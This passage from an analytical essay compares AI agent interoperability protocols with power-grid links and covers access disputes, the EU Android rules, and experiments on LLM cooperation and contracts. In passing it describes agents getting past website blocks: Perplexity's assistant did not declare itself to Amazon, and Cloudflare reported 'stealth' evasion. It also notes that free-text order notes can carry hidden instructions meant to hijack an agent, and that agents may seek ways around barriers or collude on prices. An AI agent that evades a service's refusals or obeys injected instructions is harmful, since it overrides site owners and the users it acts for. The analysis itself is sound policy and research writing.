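The evidence for limited links is more mixed. DC ties allowed some trade between the American grids without the instability of 1967, so for several decades they were probably better than either isolation or the AC connection engineers could build at the time. But Japan's converters were too small in 2011, and a strong AC connection might now work well in North America. A controllable link is most attractive when nobody yet knows how the joined system will behave, which is true of large networks of agents.

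Agents also differ from generators because they can refuse a message or ask a question, whereas physical laws determine what crosses an AC line once operators close it. Sharing a protocol therefore need not couple agents as tightly as an AC line couples grids. But messages vary in a way that megawatts don't. An agent may receive a request for a price and then an instruction to empty a bank account. Agents interpret what they receive and can pick up habits such as cheating from each other. Because they have goals, they may also look for ways around barriers.

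Grid equipment also lasts far longer than agents' software, so the fact that Japan's frequencies have lasted more than 120 years is weak evidence about how long A2A will last.

### What a DC tie between agents might be

Suppose the agents of 500 restaurants buy from a group of suppliers' agents, and every order has to pass through one gateway. The gateway could publish its own Agent Card and deal with each side as an ordinary A2A agent, so this would not require a new protocol. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar gateway, which is slow and monitored. All the main features of a DC tie have rough counterparts in a gateway like this.

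| DC tie | Gateway between groups of agents | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An operator sets how much power crosses | A cap limits how many messages, or what total quantity of goods, can cross in a day | One harmful order may fit under the cap |
| The converter makes new current | The gateway copies the product, quantity and date into a new message and drops any free text | The sender's signature no longer matches, and unusual requests fail |
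| Power has no other route across | Agents' traffic has its own channel, and the suppliers accept orders only through it | Agents may use a website or phone line meant for people |
| Either side can shut the tie | Either group's operator can close the gateway | Closing it may strand orders that are half finished |

How much a limit helps depends on what it limits. Suppose 500 restaurants each normally order 40 kilos of tomatoes a day, or 20,000 kilos in total, and a faulty software update makes every agent order 400. A limit on the number of messages would do nothing, because each restaurant would still send one order, and suppliers would receive orders for 200,000 kilos. A cap of 30,000 kilos a day on total orders would reduce the excess over normal from 180,000 kilos to 10,000.

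The cap would not catch a single restaurant that ordered 400 kilos by mistake, since the total would rise only to 20,360 kilos. A second limit, on the size of each order, could catch that. If the gateway accepted orders until it reached the cap, the first 75 restaurants would get ten times what they needed and the other 425 would get nothing. It would be better for the gateway to pause when orders suddenly jumped and alert a person to check them.

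A cap would also cause trouble in a week when the restaurants really needed 40,000 kilos, perhaps because of a festival. This is a small version of Japan's problem in 2011. It is easier to solve in software, because an operator can raise a cap in minutes, while a new converter takes years to build. But someone has to be available to make that decision and able to tell real demand from a fault. Most of the expense of such a gateway would probably be people's time.

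Checking message types would address a different danger. A free-text note in an order might contain hidden instructions meant to take over the supplier's agent. A gateway that passed on only a product code, a quantity and a date would remove the note, much as a DC tie passes power between grids without passing on the first grid's frequency. This would work well for ordering tomatoes but badly for anything that needs negotiation, such as a catering contract, because the gateway would remove the text the agents need to negotiate.

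Separation between groups can also be less complete than it looks. A single AC line alongside a DC tie would synchronise two grids again, however carefully operators controlled the tie. If the restaurants' agents and the suppliers' agents ran on the same AI model, a flaw in that model could make both groups fail on the same day without any message crossing the gateway. A shared payment service or supplier catalogue could do the same. Operators could find these hidden connections only if they knew what each agent depends on, which A2A does not require agents to disclose.

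## Does a shared protocol mean agents are allowed to connect?

A shared agent protocol may not produce cooperation, because people sometimes refuse to connect systems that use the same standard. Texas and its neighbours all use 60-hertz power, and lines have linked some of their electricity companies since the 1920s, yet most of Texas still has its own grid.

### Four decisions about power lines

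*Connecting Past and Future* (Cohn, 2022) shows that individual electricity companies, not the state, decided whether to connect across the Texas border. Keeping the federal government out, the usual explanation for Texas's separate grid, was part of their reasoning, but they also considered cost and reliability. From 1935, federal regulators oversaw companies that sold wholesale power across state lines, and this oversight could be expensive. A Utah company that asked for a rate increase in 1962 won its state's approval, then waited another two years and a month for federal regulators to reach the same result. The company put the cost at $164,000 in lost revenue and expenses. Houston's main electricity company had a favourable contract with the city and little need for its neighbour's power, so it had more to lose than to gain from a link across the state border.

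In 1942, federal regulators exempted companies that connected across state lines to supply war industries, and 16 Texas companies joined a network that reached as far as Nebraska and Tennessee. After the war, the Texas companies stopped using the interstate links, even though the equipment was still compatible and many kept the lines for emergencies. The exemption and the wartime demand ended together, so we can't tell how much each had mattered.

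On 4 May 1976, West Texas Utilities secretly connected to a sister company in Oklahoma, which put every company on the Texas grid into interstate commerce. Their parent wanted to show that its subsidiaries formed a single system, because federal law might otherwise have forced it to sell some of them. Two large Texas utilities disconnected as soon as they found out, explicitly to avoid federal regulation. The companies that stayed connected to Oklahoma suffered wide power swings and gave up in January 1977. Regulators later approved a DC tie, which solved the technical problem and left the other Texas companies outside federal regulation.

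The Baltic states had the opposite problem, because they wanted to leave a connection that worked. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had inherited Soviet power lines, and operators in Moscow controlled the grid's frequency. Their governments feared that Russia could cut them off without warning. On 8 February 2025, the three national grid operators disconnected from Russia and Belarus. They ran on their own for about a day, then joined continental Europe's grid through Poland. The Russian and continental European grids both use 50 hertz, so nobody had to change a standard. The switch still required years of work, including building heavy spinning machines that steady the frequency. The EU paid about three-quarters of the roughly €1.6 billion cost.

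Ukraine had planned a similar move for 2023. Its grid operator, Ukrenergo, disconnected from Russia and Belarus on 24 February 2022 for a three-day trial, hours before Russia invaded, and never reconnected. Ukrenergo asked the continental operators for an emergency connection, and they joined Ukraine's and Moldova's grids to theirs on 16 March. Ukraine gained support for a grid under attack, while the other countries accepted some risk that disturbances would spread to their grids. The war sped up the connection, but the operators could agree so quickly only because engineers had spent years on studies and preparation. The operators kept commercial electricity trade very small at first.

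In June 2024, Sweden's government rejected Hansa PowerBridge, a planned 700-megawatt DC cable to Germany, although the grid operators on both sides had worked on it for years. It cited prices and the design of the German market. Germany has a single wholesale price zone, even though its lines often can't carry enough power from the windy north to the industrial south. A shortage in Bavaria can therefore raise the price on the Baltic coast, and the cable could have passed that price on to southern Sweden, which already uses more power than it generates. Swedish generators would probably have gained from the cable, and households in the south would have lost. Operators can control the flow through a DC cable, but buyers at the other end can still bid up the price.

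Engineering mattered in all four cases, and in Texas it was a serious reason to stay separate. But the parties in every case had a common standard or a way to convert between two standards. They decided whether to connect based on who would regulate them, who could cut them off and who would pay more.

An agent can enter a website without permission by looking like a customer. Power lines are different, because a government can stop a cable by refusing a permit, and nobody can secretly send 700 megawatts across the Baltic.

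### Amazon and the undeclared shopper

In 2025 Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. If a user asks for a case of tinned tomatoes from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the pages in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant needs no agent protocol for this because it uses the website much as a person would.

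Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's agents into its store, and it repeated this afterwards. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser normally sends to each website to identify itself. Amazon wanted the string to show when an agent was at work, which would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Perplexity chose not to include that information.

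Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order before it took full effect. Three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

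The anti-hacking law applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, and that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so on these facts the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges replied that in that case the court had assumed, without examining the point, that the company had access. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

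Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents that enter secure systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software trade association supported Amazon because it thought the ruling left unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The digital rights group EFF welcomed the ruling as technically correct. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

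The ruling doesn't give agents a right to access websites. It concerns a preliminary order, and the judges sent the case back to the district court. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or under the law at issue if it controlled the Assistant more closely. They noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could presumably close the accounts of customers who send agents, though it would lose their business.

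Amazon refused partly for commercial reasons. It launched its own agent products in 2025. Chaffer points out in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* that agents largely ignore the advertisements that pay for many platforms. Amazon also complained that Comet generated advertising views that Amazon had to filter out at some expense. Amazon cited security too, but the judges found its evidence limited. Only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. As with Sweden's cable, the connection would have worked, but the party that refused it expected to lose from it.

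### Two ways to check out

Companies that do want to sell to agents have a choice of protocols. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, initially for purchases inside ChatGPT. Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with Shopify and several large retailers, and announced it in January 2026. In both, an agent opens a checkout, adds details such as the delivery address, and completes the purchase, while the merchant remains the seller. The Agentic Commerce Protocol can give the merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant and up to a set amount. UCP lets merchants publish a list of the functions they support, and can use AP2 to prove that the buyer approved the payment.

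Green (2026) observes in *AI Agent Standards* that MCP, A2A, UCP and the discovery protocol ARD mostly solve different problems, so there is less fragmentation than the number of protocol names suggests. The two checkout protocols do overlap, so a tomato supplier that writes its own software may have to support both to reach both companies' customers.

This split is probably shallow. The two protocols describe the same few steps, so translating between them is fairly easy, and a shop that rents its software from a platform like Shopify can leave that work to the platform. Stripe, which helped write OpenAI's protocol, has also endorsed Google's. Even with translation, OpenAI would still decide which shops appear in ChatGPT and in what order, and Google would do the same for its assistant, whichever checkout a shop uses.

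### What the EU requires of Google

US courts have so far let Perplexity avoid one kind of liability without requiring Amazon to do anything. The EU has gone further with Google. Article 6(7) of its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition rules for the largest platforms, requires Google to let other companies' services work with features that Android controls. In January 2026, the European Commission began specifying what this means for AI assistants. It announced the binding result on 16 July in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

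About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android phones, and Google had reserved many of the functions that make an assistant useful almost exclusively for its own, Gemini. The European Commission's decision opens 11 features to other assistants free of charge. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts them into four groups. For five of the features, Google may limit access to assistants that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity.

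| What a rival assistant will be able to do | Features opened | Features for which Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Start when the user speaks or presses a button | 2 | 0 |
| Use information about the user's situation | 3 | 2 |
| Act in apps and change settings | 3 | 3 |
| Use AI models on the phone and run in the background | 3 | 0 |

Google must open most features by 1 August 2027. It has to publish its final certification terms by 1 May 2027, and it or an independent certifier must then decide each application within four weeks.

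Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that certification gives Google back some of the control the DMA was supposed to remove. Every feature for acting on the user's behalf requires certification, so a rival assistant can't match Gemini's most valuable functions until it is certified. Some of the conditions are hard to test, such as being well protected against the main risks of agents. Google approves the independent certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm. In an earlier decision, the Commission refused to let Apple choose who benefits.

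Google objects that the measures open too much. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026), Kleidermacher and Liderman, who work on Android's security, write that giving downloaded agents deep access to the system undermines its protections. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published in April, before the final decision, adds that the EU's own cybersecurity law requires makers to grant only the minimum necessary access. The paper also criticises the Commission for designing the rules around today's conversational assistants, with no way to revise access rights as agents become more autonomous. By contrast, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, describes the April draft as well targeted.

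Both sides may have a point. An assistant that can open a banking app in the background deserves more scrutiny than one that only answers questions, but whether certification protects users or mainly Gemini will depend on how many rivals pass. Google won't start accepting applications until May 2027.

The decision governs access and leaves the format largely to Google, requiring neither A2A nor MCP. It covers a phone's operating system, so it doesn't oblige an online shop to serve agents. An assistant can use an app's built-in connection for a task such as sending a message only if the app has chosen to make that task available and the user agrees. With screen automation, the assistant instead operates the app in a separate window by imitating the user, and the Commission mentions only the user's consent. A shop that objects to agents could therefore be in Amazon's position on every Android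 phone in Europe.

### Huawei, WeChat and two kinds of consent

Huawei and Tencent have adopted A2A even though the American company Google started it. Huawei made it the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its phones, and agents inside other companies' apps. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Celia can hand a long task to an app's agent, operate the app's screens through that agent, or ask it for recommendations. Tencent is connecting WeChat to Celia and to other phone makers' assistants. The US government has restricted exports to Huawei since 2019, but A2A's specification is public, so Huawei didn't need an American supplier's permission to adopt it.

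WeChat's connection uses what the foundation calls "dual authorization". The announcement doesn't define the term, but Chinese discussions of phone assistants often use it to mean that both the user and the app must agree. On that reading, the user allows Celia to send a message, WeChat separately allows Celia to reach its agent, and either can refuse.

An earlier episode suggests that the app owner's consent matters. In December 2025, ByteDance's Doubao assistant appeared on a new phone and could operate other companies' apps through the screen, much as Comet uses Amazon's website. Users reported trouble logging in to WeChat, and ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate that app. Tencent, which owns WeChat, was willing to connect to assistants, but apparently through a channel over which it had some control.

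These cases are good evidence that a protocol's national origin need not divide the market, but weaker evidence that a shared protocol opens it. Huawei controls its phones and Tencent controls WeChat, which most Chinese phone users rely on, so each had something to offer the other. A small company's assistant could send WeChat the same correctly formatted request, but the company would have no way to make Tencent accept it.

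The rules on dual authorisation, where an agent needs consent from both the user and the app, also vary widely. Perplexity has so far avoided liability under US anti-hacking law with only the user's consent, while WeChat's agreement with the phone makers seems to require the app's consent as well. An agent that follows A2A could therefore be allowed to connect in the US but not in China.

### Who issues the credentials

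A service that approves some agents and refuses others needs a way to tell them apart. Chaffer warns that if agents must prove their identity and reputation through central registries, whoever runs the registries will decide which agents can operate. Companies that control the interfaces agents need have the same power. An agent may have a valid identity and clear instructions from its user and still be unable to compare prices because shops block it. Chaffer calls the resulting differences in what agents can do "agentic inequality".

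Chaffer proposes that the user decide on whose behalf an agent acts and with what authority, while the platform decides where it may act. "Know Your Agent" standards, loosely modelled on banks' checks on customers, would support this by identifying the agent and the person or organisation behind it, setting the limits of its authority, and keeping records of what it did. Agents would carry these credentials between services. Visa and Mastercard are already developing credentials for agents that make purchases.

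Services have a strong case for requiring agents to identify themselves. They need to refuse agents that are faulty, fraudulent or under an attacker's control, and they can't do so reliably if agents pose as people. Without identification, a supplier that receives 200 false orders from one broken agent may have to make every customer pass extra checks. Chaffer favours open protocols but accepts that Amazon is right to insist on identification. He also cites reports from the internet company Cloudflare that Perplexity used "stealth" techniques to get past blocks.

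Identification, however, makes agents easier to block. If the Assistant had declared itself, Amazon could have blocked it with a simple filter. If most services block agents that identify themselves, honest agents will lose business to agents that hide, and developers will learn to hide theirs. Developers are more likely to adopt a credential if declaring it sometimes gets their agents access. A supplier could, for instance, let identified agents place orders up to a certain value, and lower the limit for any that cause trouble.

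Portable credentials can make it less expensive for new companies to connect their agents, but unlike shared message formats, they can also give one issuer the power to keep a company out. Suppose ten large platforms each charge an agent's maker $50,000 for their own certification. A new company would have to spend $500,000 to reach all ten, which favours companies as large as Google. If the platforms all accepted one certificate, the cost would fall to $50,000, but the issuer could shut a company out of all ten. Several competing issuers would reduce this power if the platforms accepted certificates from all of them.

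Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a refusal protects customers or the platform's own products. A platform that blocks rival agents for security reasons should be able to show that its own agent meets the same conditions. Published criteria and an appeal to someone the platform didn't choose would also help. The EU's Android decision requires objective and non-discriminatory criteria but is weaker on appeals.

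### Access rules and formats

We can compare the two obstacles by imagining a perfect translator that converts any message between any two systems without losing anything. It would make the two checkout protocols interchangeable, and an electrical equivalent would have helped Japan in 2011.

A shared protocol would not have helped Comet, which could already use Amazon's website, or rival assistants on Android, which lacked permission to use functions the phone already had. Nor would it get an unapproved assistant into WeChat. In the largest disputes over agents so far, access rules have therefore mattered much more than formats. This counts against the hope that an open standard alone will keep markets open, and supports writers who expect power to lie with whoever controls identity, discovery and access. As language models make it easier to translate between formats, refusals of access should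 account for a growing share of the cases where agents still can't connect.

These disputes are not a representative sample, though. Courts and regulators hear about refusals by very large companies because those refusals affect millions of users and someone can afford a lawyer. A tomato supplier that would sell to any agent but has never set up the software doesn't come to their attention. For small firms, the work of adopting a protocol may still be the larger obstacle. The small number of public Agent Cards doesn't show how many firms without one are unwilling to connect and how many just haven't got round to it.

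## Can a protocol make conflict between agents less likely?

Two agents can share a protocol and still end up in a dispute that costs both owners more than a settlement would. Suppose a supplier delivers late to a restaurant, which wants $1,000 back. The restaurant has a 60% chance of winning in court, and a case would cost each side $200. The restaurant can expect to gain $400 from suing ($600 minus its costs), while the supplier can expect to lose $800 ($600 plus its costs). Any refund between $400 and $800 would leave both better off than a lawsuit.

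Political scientists have studied the same puzzle in wars. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions, rational states would all prefer some settlement to a risky and costly fight. Fearon found essentially two reasons why such states may fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to credibly promise to keep the bargain. Agents that act for companies can have both problems.

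### Why agents may not settle

In the late delivery case, the supplier's agent may have the lorry's tracking record, which the restaurant's agent hasn't seen. If the restaurant puts its chance of winning a lawsuit at 90%, it expects to get $700 from suing. If the record favours the supplier and the supplier puts the restaurant's chance at 20%, the supplier expects to lose only $400, so no refund satisfies both. The supplier's agent could describe the record, but it would have a reason to call the record favourable even if it wasn't. A protocol can help by carrying evidence that the other side can check, such as a record with the tracking company's digital signature.

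Evidence doesn't make promises believable, though. Suppose both sides accept the facts and agree on $600 off future orders. Once the restaurant has dropped its case, the supplier saves money by refusing to give the discount. A restaurant that expects this will sue, even though both sides would have preferred the deal.

Agents may also have incompatible ideas of a fair bargain. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents must choose the same arrangement or get nothing. One arrangement is worth 4 to one agent and 1 to the other, and the alternative is worth 2 to each. An agent that maximises the total will choose the first, while an agent that protects whoever is worse off will choose the second. Both principles are reasonable, but if two companies separately train their agents on different ones, the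 agents will choose different arrangements and get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents on games of this kind and found that those with a fixed principle of fairness failed to cooperate when their principles differed. Agents that could switch between principles did significantly better. However, a flexible agent is easier to exploit, because the other agent's owner gains by insisting on whichever principle benefits them most. A protocol could let agents state which principles they accept, but it couldn't remove this trade-off.

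### How a deposit makes a promise believable

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of promises that the parties can't trust. Suppose the supplier can send good tomatoes or second-rate ones, and the restaurant can pay in full or invent a complaint to avoid paying. If both cooperate by dealing honestly, each gets 3. If both defect by cheating, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents both defect and get 1 each.

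Now suppose both sides leave a deposit with a neutral holder, who keeps the deposit of anyone who defects. With a deposit of 2.5, each side's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other side cooperates | The other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, without a deposit | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, with a deposit of 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

With a deposit of D, defecting against an honest partner yields 5 − D, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if D is greater than 2. Defecting against a dishonest partner yields 1 − D, which is less than the 0 from cooperating if D is greater than 1. Any deposit greater than 2 therefore makes cooperation each side's best choice, whatever the other does. Both sides then cooperate, get 3 each and recover their deposits.

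The deposits have to bind both sides or neither. If only the supplier paid, it would deal honestly and the restaurant would cheat, so neither side would want to pay first. The holder can solve this by returning the first deposit if the second doesn't arrive.

The holder also has to recognise cheating reliably. Suppose it catches 80% of cheats but wrongly penalises 10% of honest traders. Against an honest partner, a trader who is honest earns 3 − 0.1D on average and one who cheats earns 5 − 0.8D, so the deposit, D, must be greater than about 2.9 to deter cheating. If the holder catches only half the cheats and penalises 40% of honest traders, the deposit must be greater than 20, which few restaurants would risk on an order worth 3 to them.

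### What the protocol would have to carry

A deposit works only if the holder knows who is making the promise and the promise is specific enough to check. Both sides must also trust the holder, and someone has to decide whether the tomatoes were second-rate. A2A provides much of the identification but little of the rest.

| What a deposit needs | What A2A's core provides | What other systems can add |
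|---|---|---|
| Identity | Signed Agent Cards and client logins | Public registries of agents |
| A checkable promise | Text or structured data, with no standard type for an offer or acceptance | A checkout with fixed items and prices, and signed proof of the buyer's approval |
| A neutral holder | Nothing | An escrow company, or a program on a blockchain |
| A way to settle disputes | Nothing | Courts, arbitrators or a card network's refund procedure |

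FIPA-ACL, a language for software agents that a standards group developed in the late 1990s, had separate message types for proposing a deal, accepting a proposal and rejecting one. A program could therefore recognise an acceptance without interpreting any prose. In A2A, by contrast, "we can do forty kilos at $3" is ordinary message content, and the restaurant's agent has to work out whether it is a firm offer or an estimate. But FIPA-ACL's message types didn't make promises binding. The language defined each type largely by what the sender believed and intended, which an outsider can't check.

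Payment protocols now supply some of the missing evidence. AP2's signed "mandates", which *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) mentions, help a supplier show that the restaurant authorised a purchase, but they can't show that the supplier sent good tomatoes.

According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, has public registries for agents' identities, for feedback from those who have dealt with them, and for reports by independent validators. Some validators repeat an agent's work and lose money if they report dishonestly. This method works much better for a calculation, which a computer can run again, than for a delivery of goods.

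Chan and colleagues expect smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that move money when set conditions are met, to be the most promising commitment devices for agents in the short term. The other party can read the program before agreeing. But the program can't check facts about the physical world, such as whether a tomato is ripe, without a reliable outside source of information. Companies could add deposits to A2A through an extension, but no official extension does this.

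Most orders probably don't need a deposit. A restaurant that buys from the same supplier twice a week can punish it for bad tomatoes by going elsewhere. Deposits matter more between firms that have never done business together, and A2A should make deals between such firms more common.

### Experiments with binding agreements

The best evidence on enforceable promises comes from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *CoopEval* tested the same models on the same games under different arrangements, so differences between the models can't explain the average effects. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The games were a prisoner's dilemma and three others in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times,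 for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

In the contract version, each agent proposed payments that depended on what the players did. The agents voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to accept the winning one. A contract that makes a lone defector compensate its partner works much like the deposit. In the mediator version, agents could let a third party choose for them, under published rules that depended on how many others had done the same.

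The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the agents achieved. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users kept switching to the models that scored best.

| Arrangement | Average across the models | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' records and those of their past partners | 23% | Not measured |
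| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators helped a great deal, and competition between models strengthened the effect. Reputation did much worse, even though in theory it can support full cooperation. The models even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, and giving them more history made the results slightly worse. This is reason to doubt that a registry of ratings would keep agents honest, at least with models like these, the newest of which are about a year old.

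Three runs per combination are too few to compare particular pairs of models, but the averages are based on thousands of decisions. A more serious limitation is that the software saw every move and enforced every contract perfectly. Nobody had to prove that the tomatoes were second-rate, so a real protocol would probably achieve less than 80% with the same models.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested promises among larger groups. In its bank-run game, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money. The bank survives if enough of them stay, but each withdrawal forces it to sell assets at a discount, which gives the others more reason to leave. Seven models played five games each. The bank failed in 77% of games when depositors could not communicate or make commitments. When they could form a coalition whose members had to keep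 their money in, the failure rate fell to 26%.

Paying for promises was less effective. When the bank offered depositors money to stay, about 30% of participants across all the experiment's games committed early, compared with 60% when they organised themselves. No arrangement was best in every game. In a game about lenders renewing a company's debt, agreements the borrower requested without payment did better than coalitions. The arrangements that worked secured broad commitment before agents began to protect themselves, so if a protocol lets agents commit only after trouble starts, their commitments might come too late.

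Coalition members could also see one another's positions, while agents in the comparison group couldn't communicate. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from binding promises and how much from shared information. Each game used copies of a single model, whereas agents from different companies would often use different ones.

### What talk can do without enforcement

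Most A2A messages don't commit agents to anything. In theory, such messages can't solve a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because an agent can promise to cooperate and still gain by defecting. They can solve a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is best for everyone as long as the others cooperate too. Agents have a reason to believe each other there because none of them gains by lying about wanting to cooperate.

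The results for stag hunts fit the theory. In a pilot study with four players, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that one-word messages raised cooperation among four different models from 0% to 96.7%. Groups of two same-family pairs cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a much larger test with four small models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B). Each of 19,200 pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Half of the pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before every round. Agents changed their choice between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages also raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated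 by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

The effect was very uneven, with changes of choice falling by 83 points for Qwen but only 8 for Falcon. Without messages, most of the Qwen agents had switched choices every round, which makes little sense in these games. Much of the average improvement therefore came from correcting an odd habit of two small models, and we can infer little from it about whether messages would build trust between stronger ones. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that in another prisoner's dilemma, messages generally helped Llama 4 Maverick cooperate but made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative.

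Cooperation also depends on what a channel lets agents see and how quickly it delivers messages. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports that cooperation declined more slowly over ten rounds when agents could see what the others did. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), pairs of agents exploited each other more often when messages took five seconds to arrive than when they arrived immediately, but exploitation was lower at 20 seconds than at five. The best delay probably depends on the game and the models, so A2A's designers can't use this result to decide how fast messages should travel.

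### Typed offers in a simulated market

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace shows how agents behave under a protocol with a standard format for offers. A customer's agent can search for businesses and exchange text with them. A business's agent can send an order proposal listing items, quantities and prices, and the customer's agent accepts by sending a payment that identifies the proposal. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

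The agents hardly compared offers, even though the format made comparison easy. They accepted the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third, so the fastest business had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A tomato supplier would gain more from answering quickly than from lowering its price. A protocol might reduce this problem by holding offers for ten seconds and releasing them together. That could work because several of the stronger models showed little preference for the first business in a list of search results.

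Invented awards and reviews in businesses' descriptions also drew extra payments from GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted them almost completely. If awards came with signatures that agents could check, weaker models would have some protection. But the experiment had no version without typed offers, so it can't show whether typed offers prevent disputes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

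### How commitment can support threats

A mechanism that makes promises believable can do the same for threats. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the example of two drivers heading towards each other. If one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve. An assistant that is better at committing itself may likewise get its way at others' expense, which could start an arms race in commitments.

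Suppose a supplier and a restaurant can share a gain of 10 from a deal. The supplier's agent leaves a deposit of 6 that it will lose if it accepts less than 9. The restaurant can take 1 or get nothing, so it takes 1. But if the restaurant's agent also leaves a deposit on the same terms, an equal split would leave each side with 5 − 6 = −1. Both would rather walk away with nothing, so the deposits prevent a deal worth 10.

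A holder could refuse any deposit unless both sides had signed its terms. That would allow mutual promises and block this threat within that system. But the supplier could still make a similar threat outside it by publishing instructions that forbid its agent to accept less than 9, if the restaurant believed that nobody would change them.

Binding promises have other drawbacks. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent that misunderstands its user may commit money to something the user doesn't want, and that an agreement that suits both agents may harm people outside it. Letting agents leave after giving notice limits the damage from mistakes, and commitments can still be useful. In Fu and colleagues' debt game, the most successful agreements allowed lenders to leave after one round's notice.

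### Whether the model matters more than the protocol

Some models may be more cooperative than others, whatever protocol they use. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which new generations of agents inherited successful strategies from earlier ones. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. All three groups had the same rules, so the differences came from the models.

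Those models were from 2024. The newer ones in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment differed much less from each other when they had no contracts or other arrangements. Almost all of them defected almost every time, though they were told to care only about their own points. GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. For agents with selfish instructions, a naturally cooperative model therefore seems a poor substitute for an enforceable agreement.

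The models' payoffs differed far more with contracts than without them. GPT-4o's average payoff was 45% of the gain from full cooperation, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114%. A model can exceed 100% because contracts can transfer payoffs between players. This 69-point gap is almost as large as the 73 points that contracts added on average. A company with a weak agent could therefore do poorly under a system that helps most of its users.

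Writing a good contract is part of the difficulty. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the models' proposals made cooperation the best choice whatever the other player did. In a game about trusting a partner with an investment, most models managed this only 50–67% of the time. Yet one good proposal was often enough for the whole group, because the other agents could recognise it and vote for it. A protocol could therefore help weaker agents by including a few standard contracts that people had already tested. A restaurant's agent would then only have to fill in the quantity, the date and the size of the deposit.

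## Can a protocol make collusion more likely?

Deposits that make a restaurant and its supplier keep their promises could also enforce a price-fixing deal among suppliers, since a supplier that broke the deal would lose its deposit. Even without a deal, each supplier may keep its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it lowers its price, and a protocol can affect how soon they find out.

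### How long a price cut stays secret

Suppose several tomato suppliers each earn 10 a day while they all keep prices high. A supplier that undercuts the rest earns 16 a day until they notice. Then they all cut their prices and earn 4 a day from then on. Each supplier values income one day away at 0.9 of income today, income two days away at 0.9², and so on. Colluding forever is therefore worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If rivals take L days to react, undercutting is worth:

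160 − 120 × 0.9^L

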